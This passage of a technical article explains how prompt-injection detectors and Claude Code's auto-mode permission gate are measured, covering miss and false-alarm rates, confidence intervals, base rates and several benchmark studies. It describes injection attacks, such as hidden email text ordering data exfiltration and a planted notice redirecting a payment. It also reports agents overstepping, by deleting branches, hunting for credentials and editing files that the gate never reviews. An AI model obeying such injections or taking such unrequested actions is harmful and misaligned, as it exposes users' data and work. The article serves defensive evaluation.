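# False-negative rates of prompt-injection detectors and what they show about agent safety

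## What an injection detector does and how its errors are counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker tries to make the system follow the attacker's instructions by placing text in material the system reads. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attacker as a third party to the conversation, neither the user nor the AI. The attack matters most for AI agents, in which a language model works through a task by calling tools, such as those that search a mailbox, open a web page or run a command. What a tool returns is called a tool output, and strangers often wrote part of it. An injection that arrives through a web page, an email, a file or a tool output is called an indirect prompt injection.

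Anthropic gives an example of prompt injection in which a user asks an agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One email looks like a vendor's inquiry but also contains instructions in white text, which the agent can read but the user cannot see. The instructions tell the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies.

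A prompt injection does not require a software flaw in the usual sense. The model takes in the user's request and the vendor's email as one stream of text, and Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On* that a sentence's place in that stream does not determine whether it is an instruction or data. Some developers train the model to ignore instructions in data, and others keep untrusted data away from the component that plans actions. A separate classifier is the easiest defence to adopt because it requires no change to the model or the agent.

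### Where a classifier can stand

A detector is a classifier that screens incoming text for prompt injections before or as the agent reads it. In the email example, it would screen the vendor's message, including its hidden lines. An action gate is a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's proposed action. It would run later, when the agent tried to forward the confidential emails.

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a check that runs on both an agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. In one example, a user asks for the weather in Tokyo and the agent prepares two calls, one to a weather service and one that would wire $1,000 to an unknown recipient. The check compares each call with the user's goal and stops the transfer. It would also flag a weather report that came back with the user's bank balance attached. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes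 a coding agent that uses separate classifiers, one to detect injections in tool outputs and one to gate actions.

A gate needs information about what the user wanted, because forwarding email is the right action in some tasks. But it can also stop a dangerous action that no attacker prompted, such as an agent deleting files after misreading a request. Detectors differ in what happens after they flag something. In the deployments Liu describes, the system drops the flagged output or halts the task and asks a human. Anthropic's detector passes the text on with a warning to distrust it, so the agent still reads the injection.

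### Four rates from one table

Suppose an operator tests a detector on 1,000 tool outputs, of which 100 contain an injection. The detector flags 95 of those 100 and 9 of the 900 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 104 | 896 | 1,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of attacks that the detector lets through. If it lets through 5 of 100 attacks, its miss rate is 5%. A defender can read this as the chance that an injection, once it arrives, gets past the detector. Papers often report the share caught instead, here 95%, as recall or the true-positive rate.

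The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the detector flags, here 9 of 900, or 1%. The operator can use it to estimate how often ordinary work will set off the detector.

Someone who reviews the alarms needs to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged items that are attacks. Here it is 95 of 104, or 91%. Precision depends on the mix of traffic as well as on the detector. In this test, one output in ten carries an injection. Precision would fall steeply where injections are rare, even if the other two rates stayed the same.

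Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is (95 + 891) / 1,000, or 98.6%. It supports a safety argument least of the four, though it sounds the most reassuring, because a detector that never flagged anything would reach 90% on the same test while missing every attack.

A gate's error rates have the same names as a detector's but different denominators. Anthropic defines its gate's false-negative rate as the fraction of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, including actions that no attacker caused. The percentages alone therefore can't show whether a detector that misses 5% of injected texts is better or worse than a gate that misses 5% of dangerous actions.

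### The threshold

Most detectors give each text a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score reaches a threshold that the operator sets. OpenAI's sample configuration uses 0.7, and Liu ran detectors at a default of 0.5. This threshold, also called the operating point, determines both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. Since some harmless outputs score higher than some attacks, lowering the threshold to catch more attacks also flags more harmless text. In Liu's running example, a banking tool confirms a change with the message "Password updated." The detector PIGuard gives this message a score of 1.00, the top of the scale, so hardly any usable threshold would let it through.

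Allowing a few more false alarms can greatly reduce the number of attacks a detector misses. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a text classifier, RoBERTa, on a mixture of injections and other adversarial prompts. On test data from the same sources, it caught an average of 55% of attacks over three splits of the data when they allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts, 96% at 5%, and 98% at 10%. A vendor could honestly advertise a miss rate of either 45% or 2% for the same classifier.

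Researchers therefore fix the false-alarm rate, often at 1%, and report the share of attacks each detector catches at that rate. The limit is low because harmless outputs far outnumber injected ones and an agent reads many of them per task. If a task involved 20 harmless outputs and false alarms were independent, a 1% rate would cause at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) set the limit at 0.1%. Its detector caught 65.3% of attacks at that rate, and the best earlier detector caught 9.4%.

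Summary scores that cover all thresholds can hide poor detection at strict thresholds. The most common is ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In OpenAI's test of its own check, gpt-4.1-nano had a ROC AUC of 0.943, but its recall was 0.000 at a 1% false-alarm rate. This could happen if just six of the test's 500 harmless samples tied at the highest score, because any threshold that flagged even one attack would also flag those six, giving a false-alarm rate of at least 1.2%.

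A detector's measured error rates also depend on when its threshold is chosen and on which data. Liu chose the 1% threshold on the same harmless outputs used in the evaluation, and notes that this favours the detectors because an operator has to choose in advance. For their main comparison, Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold on separate validation data and fixed it before the test, which is closer to what an operator can do in deployment.

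### How much a test set can support

Five misses in 100 attacks do not show that the true miss rate is 5%. Another 100 attacks of the same kind might have produced three misses, or eight. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, computed by a method whose ranges would contain the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. For a proportion p observed in n trials, the textbook formula is

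p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.05 and n = 100 the square root is about 0.022, and the interval runs from 0.7% to 9.3%.

This formula relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated evaluations and found that with 100 items its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the detector has no misses, the result a developer would most like to report. In that case p and the square root are both 0, and the interval shrinks to a single point, as though the test had proved the detector perfect. The bootstrap, which builds an interval by resampling the test results, has the same defect, because if the original results contain no misses, neither will any resample.

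Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where the standard error is computed from the possible true rate instead of the observed one. For the example above, it runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, so the measured 5% miss rate is compatible with a detector that misses one attack in ten. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using the bootstrap on small test sets and cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics.

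For a test with no failures at all there is a shortcut. If the true miss rate is p, a detector catches all of n independent attacks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would be just a 5% fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. If a detector catches all of 100 attacks, its true miss rate could still be 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 attacks without a miss, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

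Medical researchers use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* pairs it with questions about how thoroughly the study looked for harm and how many patients it followed for how long. The first question applies directly to detectors, because catching every weak attack is little evidence that a detector would catch stronger ones. The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender. Even in a test set of thousands of attacks, a category with 30 attacks and no misses supports an upper bound of only 10% on that category's miss rate.

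Detector test sets violate the independence condition more easily than any other. In one of Liu's tests, a detector caught all 584 injected outputs, which would put its miss rate below about 0.5% (3/584). But Liu made those outputs from only 62 attack strings. If outputs that share a string tend to pass or fail together, the effective sample size is closer to 62, and the bound rises towards 5%. Small samples also limit estimates of false-alarm rates. Each of Akinrele and Gowda's test splits held 40 harmless prompts, and 1% of 40 is less than half a prompt. Even with no false alarms on all 40, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 7.5%, so the data cannot precisely establish the false-alarm rate that goes with their 55% catch rate.

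An interval around a measured rate does not account for types of attack that the test left out. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and treats the detection rates as upper bounds, because an adaptive attacker, who changes the attack in response to the defence, would lower them.

### From a missed injection to harm

A miss rate measures how often a detector fails to flag injected text. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that make the whole agent do what the attacker wanted. Completed harm is the actual effect outside the agent, such as confidential emails reaching a stranger. A missed injection does harm only if the agent obeys it and nothing later stops the action.

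OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email, reported by outside researchers, that posed as a follow-up on restructuring plans and told the user's assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time with one particular user request. OpenAI says most attempts it knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. If the model complies, a later check looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, and either blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm it.

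For attacks that the detector misses, the steps multiply:

rate of completed harm = miss rate × share of missed attacks that the agent obeys × share of obeyed attacks that nothing stops

Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 5% of attacks, the agent obeys 40% of those, and 25% of the obeyed attacks cause harm. Then 0.5% of all attacks cause harm. Each rate has to be measured on the attacks that got past the previous step. Combining a miss rate from one test with an obedience rate from another assumes that the attacks a detector misses are no more persuasive than the rest. OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise. It finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, and that classifiers on incoming text do not usually catch the fully developed ones. The calculation also leaves out attacks that the detector flags but does not block. Some of those may succeed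 too where a flag only adds a warning, as in Claude Code.

Published attack success rates are measured at different points in this chain. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes how two benchmarks measure success. On AgentDojo, a test for tool-calling agents, the attack aims to make the agent call a malicious function, and it can succeed even if the agent then finishes the user's task. WASP, a test for web agents, has one rate for agents that the injection diverts at any point and another for agents that complete the attacker's task. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the agent OpenClaw, separates acceptance of an injection from the harmful action that follows. Where acceptance was uncertain, the researchers planted the poisoned content in the agent's files beforehand, which guaranteed 100% acceptance. The resulting figure is the rate of harmful action given a successful injection, so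 reading it as an attack success rate would overstate the danger.

A low rate can also mean that the agent never encountered the attack. In the 20 scenarios of *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), over the first three positions, each extra turn before the planted text appeared cut the odds of success to roughly a third, largely because more tasks ended before the agent reached the text. Attacks failed at every position in five scenarios, which called for destructive or highly privileged actions, such as deleting files, that the model's safety training appears to suppress. Anthropic excludes attacks that the model never encountered from its figures for browser agents.

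Completed harm is the natural unit for an error budget. The operator sets this budget in advance as the amount of failure a system is allowed over a stated period, then compares it with what occurs.

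## Claude Code's auto mode: one permission gate with several miss rates

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files, runs shell commands and accesses the network from a developer's own machine. In its original mode, it asks the user before most of these actions. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the number of requests grew. Some turned the requests off entirely. In March 2026, Anthropic released auto mode, in which classifiers decide in the user's place. The announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, presented it as a middle path with less risk than skipping permissions altogether.

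Anthropic has published several error rates for auto mode's permission gate, and outside researchers have also measured it. The miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, mostly because the tests counted different sets of dangerous actions. The gate also changed between some of the tests.

### What auto mode checks

Auto mode combines a detector with an action gate. The detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, only adds warnings to suspicious tool outputs, so the gate must do any blocking.

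Stopping injections is only part of the gate's job. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal in ways the user would not approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy. An injection may have redirected it. Or the model may have goals of its own, though Anthropic says it does not currently see this in practice. Anthropic tuned the gate to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had real examples of both. In one example, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" of a code repository, and the agent tried to delete every remote branch whose name matched a pattern. In another, the agent hit a login error and began searching the machine for other credentials.

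Many actions never reach the gate. Claude Code allows reading and searching without review, along with any action the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows any Python script. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip the gate, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. Shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and edits elsewhere on the machine go to the gate.

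The gate receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent could not cause a bad decision by, for example, claiming that the user had already agreed. It removed tool outputs because injected text arrives in them. If a file contains an instruction to post the project's passwords to an outside web address and the agent tries to follow it, the gate can still judge that the tool call does not fit the user's request, even though it never receives the file.

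This design leaves the gate without information it sometimes needs. If the agent cancels a job named "abc123", the gate's input doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list of jobs or made it up. When Anthropic added the agent's prose and the tool outputs to the input, the gate performed worse on overeager actions. Of the combinations Anthropic tested, tool calls alone led to the fewest misses, but the gate then also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

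### The March 2026 error table

Anthropic tested the gate on three sets of actions. To measure false alarms, it used 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. To measure misses, it collected 52 overeager actions from real sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. It also generated 1,000 attempts at data exfiltration (sending private data to an outsider), such as posting sensitive data to a website, pushing code to an untrusted repository, or hiding credentials in a web address.

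| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", measures how often the gate allows actions that exceed the agent's authority when the agent is trying to help, so it is not a miss rate for prompt injections. The exfiltration set is closer to what a hijacked agent might attempt, but the gate still judges the agent's action, not the injected text. The post gives no miss rate for the probe, which is the only part of auto mode that searches text for injections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an outside test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded with auto mode on, but that result reflects the model, the probe and the gate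 together.

The 17% miss rate on real overeager actions comes from nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 9% to 30%. The corresponding intervals are 4.4% to 7.3% for the exfiltration attempts and 0.3% to 0.5% for false alarms. The test therefore measures how often the gate interrupts harmless work far more precisely than how often it lets a real overeager action through.

Stage 1's miss rate of 6.6% does not match any whole number of misses out of 52. Three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figure could be an average over several runs, but the post does not explain it. If 6.6% is an average, the 17% may also be one, which would make the count of nine misses approximate.

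The interval also leaves out two likely sources of error. First, the set of 52 includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. Unnoticed ones may have been subtler, and the gate may miss a larger share of them. Second, Anthropic used this set to design the gate. It tuned stage 1 to catch more of these actions than stage 2, and it compared the alternative inputs on them. A design usually does somewhat worse on new cases than on the ones used to develop it.

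In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the gate identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "Clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite a shared branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the gate's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The same weakness probably explains why the gate missed fewer exfiltration attempts, since users seldom say anything resembling permission to send their credentials to a stranger.

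Anthropic's May post *How we contain Claude across products* reports that auto mode catches "roughly 83% of overeager behaviors before they execute", but doesn't mention that the figure comes from 52 cases. It adds that any probabilistic defence misses something, and that such protection "can't stand alone".

### How the two stages combine

Stage 1 is instructed to err towards blocking and gives a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. Stage 2 examines only the actions that stage 1 flags, using the same input but reasoning step by step before it decides. The gate therefore blocks an action only if both stages flag it, which lowers false alarms and raises misses.

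Of 10,000 harmless calls, stage 1 flags 850. Stage 2 clears about 95% of those and leaves 40 false alarms. If f₁ is stage 1's false-alarm rate and f₂ is the share of those false alarms that stage 2 upholds, then

false-alarm rate of both stages = f₁ × f₂ = 0.085 × 0.047 = 0.004

A dangerous action has two chances to escape. It can pass stage 1, or stage 1 can flag it and stage 2 can release it. If m₁ is stage 1's miss rate and m₂ is the share of flagged dangerous actions that stage 2 releases, then

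miss rate of both stages = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

With the March figures for overeager actions, 0.17 = 0.066 + 0.934 × m₂, so m₂ is about 0.11, meaning stage 2 lets through roughly one in nine of the dangerous actions it reviews. Out of 1,000 overeager actions, 66 would pass stage 1 and another 104 would pass stage 2, so stage 2 would cause more of the misses even though it is the more careful check. For synthetic exfiltration, stage 2 lets through about 4% of the attempts it reviews.

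Anthropic could have cut the misses to 6.6% by using stage 1 alone, but developers would have noticed the extra false alarms. When Claude Code blocks a call, it gives the agent a reason and tells it to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, it stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present. At stage 1's false-alarm rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 after about 235 harmless calls. With both stages, it would take about 5,000.

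Under this arrangement, a false alarm usually leads to just one retry, but the agent also gets more than one try at a dangerous goal. If the gate missed each attempt independently with a probability of 17%, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Attempts at the same goal are unlikely to be independent, because the gate checks them against the same user messages. The agent may also give up after the first block. Even so, the miss rate per session can be higher than the miss rate per action.

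### Ambiguous requests and unreviewed edits

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests that a reasonable person might make but that leave the limits unclear. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 prompts in four families: deleting stale code branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting unhealthy services and deleting stored files. Within each family, the prompts vary in how explicit the instruction is, how many targets it could cover and whether it concerns a low-impact or high-impact system. For example, the user might name the job to cancel, or might only write that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

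For each prompt, a fixed rule determined which targets the user had authorised and which the agent had to leave alone. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once per prompt under auto mode, in isolated containers with mock versions of the command-line tools. One run timed out. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were unsafe.

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | Miss rate |
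|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the gate reviewed | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% |
| Project-file edits the gate did not review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% |

Of the 253 actions, 93 (37%) were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review by the gate. The agent often made these edits because it could not find the command it expected. For example, when the tool for cancelling jobs seemed to be missing, it opened the file that listed the jobs and removed entries there. It was trying to finish the task, not to avoid the gate.

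Coverage is the share of relevant actions that reach the classifier at all, and a full miss rate has to include it:

miss rate of the system = share of dangerous actions not covered + share covered × miss rate of the gate

In this test, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions (36%) bypassed the gate, and the gate missed 70.3% of the other 91. The system's overall miss rate was therefore 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.703, or 81%. Even a perfect gate would have left it at 36%.

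That 36% depends heavily on the test's design. Of the 51 unsafe edits, 49 came from the family about deleting stored files, where a file in the project directory stood in for the storage service. With a real cloud service, editing a local list would not usually delete anything unless another tool later applied the change. Ji and colleagues point out that some real systems work this way, such as those that configure servers from files in a repository. How much coverage a developer loses depends on whether the project contains such files. The same family produced 78 of the 115 misses. The miss rate for the other three families is 64%, still far above Anthropic's figure.

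Some of the labels may be wrong. Another model, Claude Opus, judged each action using the conversation and the list of authorised targets. A human annotator checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with 44. The six disputes were over edits with no clear target and over whether editing a file made an otherwise authorised change unsafe. Reversing all six labels would lower the miss rate only to 79.6%. But the annotator checked only a sample, and if the judge were wrong equally often elsewhere, about 30 of the 253 labels would be in doubt. Errors on that scale could move the miss rate by several percentage points, but not close to 17%.

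The researchers also ran the same prompts without auto mode, and the agent completed 38 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 42 with auto mode. The agent gained five tasks in the family about restarting services, where the gate blocked production restarts that the user had not authorised, and lost one in the family about stored files. With a single run per prompt, a difference of four tasks is too small to show much benefit on this workload.

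### How 17% and 81% can both be right

Ji and colleagues say their rate and Anthropic's are not directly comparable, and attribute the gap to the workload. They describe Anthropic's 17% as a figure for production traffic, but it came from 52 actions that somebody had picked out as overeager. Only Anthropic's false-alarm rate came from ordinary traffic.

Unreviewed edits explain the smaller part of the gap. Leaving them out lowers AmPermBench's miss rate from 81% to 70%, which is still far above 17%. The benchmark puts authorised and unauthorised targets side by side. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" covers a job named job-dev-4812-a but not one named job-dev-4812-s. The agent can look up the list of jobs, but the gate does not receive tool outputs, so it must judge mostly from the names. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect the gate from injected text,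 and AmPermBench consists of cases where it makes the gate less accurate.

A more lenient threshold would not explain the results, because it would have reduced false alarms. On the actions the gate reviewed, false alarms rose from Anthropic's 0.4% to 31.9%. When both error rates rise together, the classifier is worse at telling safe actions from dangerous ones. In AmPermBench, the error rates did shift as they would under a stricter threshold when the prompt concerned a high-impact system instead of a low-impact one. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, and false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

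A gate's miss rate therefore depends on the mix of dangerous actions it screens. If nine in ten of an operator's dangerous actions resembled Anthropic's 52 and the rest resembled those in AmPermBench, the miss rate would be 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81%, or 23%. With an even split, it would be 49%. Neither study estimates the mix for ordinary users.

Anthropic's own miss rate could also be higher if it counted actions that bypass the gate. The March table starts with stage 1, so the 17% appears to cover only actions that reach the gate. If one dangerous action in ten were an edit inside the project, which the gate doesn't check, the miss rate for the whole system would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.17, or about 25%.

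### The gate and human reviewers

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans, and supported the decision by comparing the gate with people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the request.

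The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, a miss rate of 86%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, a miss rate of 11%. It missed six commands that the testers refused. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate did not change with the length of the session.

The gap is too large for sampling error to explain, but the testers were poor stand-ins for developers guarding their own work, because they worked in an environment that existed only for the study. Someone who could lose a week of work may read a deletion command more closely than someone paid to finish a session. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more attentive than usual. Figures from real use do not settle whether developers review requests more carefully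 than the testers did. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission requests, but most requests are harmless, so even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve most of them. It also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve.

The choice of commands favoured the gate. In March its typical mistake was to accept a vague remark as consent for a drastic step, but when a clearly dangerous command is substituted into an unrelated task, there is little to mistake for consent. Anthropic does not say how many different commands were among the 1,053. If the study reused a small set, the 89% is based on fewer independent cases than it seems. The post also omits the study's false-alarm rates, but comparing two reviewers requires both miss rates and false-alarm rates.

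The August study is good evidence that auto mode catches more blatant dangers than a person who clicks through requests. The study did not include people who check every action, and Anthropic conceded in its March post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is a closer measure of completed harm than any miss rate. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The percentages cover only flagged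 sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

### Apollo Research's synthetic attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and safety-related threats. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the gate against them. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set that Anthropic had never had access to.

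On this second set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the second set is more informative, because a developer can patch the particular attacks it has been shown. If the old miss rate there was also 12%, the new one would be about 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02, or 7.8%. Anthropic gives neither a separate miss rate for the second set nor the number of attacks, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the improvement.

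Anthropic warns that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic", because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. The rate on real traffic could be higher. In March the gate missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic exfiltration attempts, presumably because well-meant actions are harder to recognise as dangerous.

Anthropic improved the gate mainly by giving it more information. The gate now receives a repository's visibility, public or private, and its current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. These additions restore some of the information the March design had removed, although the gate still does not receive tool outputs in general. Because of these changes, Ji and colleagues tested an older gate than the one Apollo finished with. The gate ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and Anthropic's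 documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. The August post does not repeat the March table for the newer version, so the 17% figure is for a gate that Anthropic has since replaced.

### Measurements from September and October 2026

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, tested what auto mode with Sonnet 5 would permit, whether or not an agent would ever try it. For each of the 97 ordinary tasks in AgentDojo, they generated calls that the task did not need and had the agent propose them. In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. An injection planted in the notice instructs the agent to change a different payment so that the money goes to the attacker. Both changes use the same tool, so the gate has to distinguish them by their details.

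Auto mode would have allowed every call that the attacker needed in 74 of 581 attacks, or 12.7%. This is the gate's miss rate, not an attack success rate. When Sharma and colleagues weighted each unnecessary call by the harm it could do, auto mode allowed 30% of the weighted total, while the four other defences in their main comparison allowed between 8% and 13%. Auto mode was more permissive than the other defences, and it also refused the fewest legitimate calls, between 1.3% and 2.5%.

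The 30% is a demanding measure because it counts unnecessary calls as well as dangerous ones. Checking an account balance counts as excess if the task does not require it, though with a low weight, and Anthropic designed the gate to stop destructive actions, not superfluous ones. The researchers' own rules supplied 73% of the labels, with no independent check from AgentDojo. When the researchers repeated the test on identical inputs, the gate gave the same verdict about 95% of the time, so running each case only once, as most of these studies did, adds some noise to any miss rate.

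The test's result depended on where the instruction to make a call appeared. In setup runs that put it in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. The gate treats the user's words as authoritative, so it offers little protection when an attacker gets a user to paste in the instructions. Anthropic had seen this problem in February 2026, before auto mode's release, when a researcher persuaded an employee to run a prompt with a hidden request to send out cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Anthropic concluded that a classifier has nothing anomalous to catch in such a case, and that only limits on which files and addresses the agent can reach would stop the attack.

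A dangerous action can also reach the gate without any visible sign of danger. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that removes old build files and recompiles a program. Depending on a file in the project, the command can delete only temporary files or the source code. The gate's record of tool calls would include the text of a harmful script the agent wrote earlier in the session, but not the text of one that was already in the project.

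Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Harm occurred in 62.7% of these tasks under auto mode and in 71.6% with no approval step. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 coding tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. These are rates of harm per task, so they also reflect how often the agent attempted anything dangerous. The runs without approval used different agent software, which makes the comparison imperfect. The researchers ran auto mode's rules and two-stage design with an OpenAI model as the classifier and GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, so the results apply to the design rather than to the gate that Anthropic's customers use.

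In a second comparison, the researchers kept the same models and agent software but replaced auto mode's classifier with their own approval system, Caper, which runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and judges what it did before making the result permanent. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden behaviour and from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER. The larger improvement came on tasks that the researchers had designed around this weakness, and neither benchmark includes an attacker who knows about the trial run and delays the harm until after it.

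## PIDS-Bench: false alarms when injections are rare

The detector in the first worked example caught 95% of injections and flagged 1% of harmless outputs. One output in ten carried an injection in that test, and 91% of the detector's alarms were real. If only one output in 1,000 carried an injection, 100,000 outputs would include 100 attacks and 99,900 harmless outputs. The same detector would flag 95 of the attacks and 999 of the harmless outputs, so its precision, the share of its alarms that are real, would fall to 8.7% (95/1,094).

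### Axelsson's base-rate argument

Bayes' theorem gives the precision for any mix of traffic. If b is the base rate (the share of outputs that are attacks), m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The numerator is flagged attacks as a share of all outputs. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged. When attacks are rare, the second share is much larger than the first unless f is about as small as b. At one attack per 1,000 outputs, the example detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095% for half of its alarms to be real. Catching every attack would raise its precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

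Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small network that logs a million records and suffers two break-ins a day, each of which leaves traces in ten records. If a detector caught every break-in and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless records, a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its ability to recognise attacks does. Several of the detectors whose published tests he reviewed had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than his scenario allowed.

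He also calculated the probability that an event without an alarm is harmless. It is close to 1 for almost any detector, because nearly all events are harmless. In the example above, 99.995% of the outputs that pass the detector are clean, but 99.9% would be clean with no detector at all, so the high figure is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

The base rate in these calculations is an assumption. Axelsson called his probabilities subjective. An agent that answers mail from the public will encounter more injections than one that reads a company's internal files. The rate can also change quickly. If a wave of attacks raised it to one output in 100, the example detector's precision would rise to 49%.

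### Harmless text that resembles an attack

The false-alarm rate also depends on the traffic, because some harmless text looks much more like an attack than the rest. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested seven detectors on such text. Shire and Kim used four as released and trained the other three themselves: a model based on word frequencies (TF-IDF with logistic regression) and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa-v3. Of the four released detectors, ProtectAI and DeBERTa-PI are designed to detect injections, while PromptGuard 2 and Llama Guard 3-1B are designed for broader safety purposes. Shire and Kim froze the test sets, published checksums that would reveal any later change, and fixed the thresholds before running the tests.

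Their headline measure on ordinary data is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. DeBERTa-v3 scored 0.988 on held-out data similar to its training data and flagged only 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But 53% of the prompts in that test set were injections, and F1 depends on that share because precision does.

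Shire and Kim then ran the detectors on 1,472 harmless prompts about subjects such as security, system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and the behaviour of AI models. They took 872 from three public collections of prompts and conversations, choosing by topic and not by whether any detector had flagged them. They wrote the other 600 to be difficult.

| Detector | F1 on ordinary test data | Harmless prompts from public sources flagged | Harmless prompts written for the test flagged |
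|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
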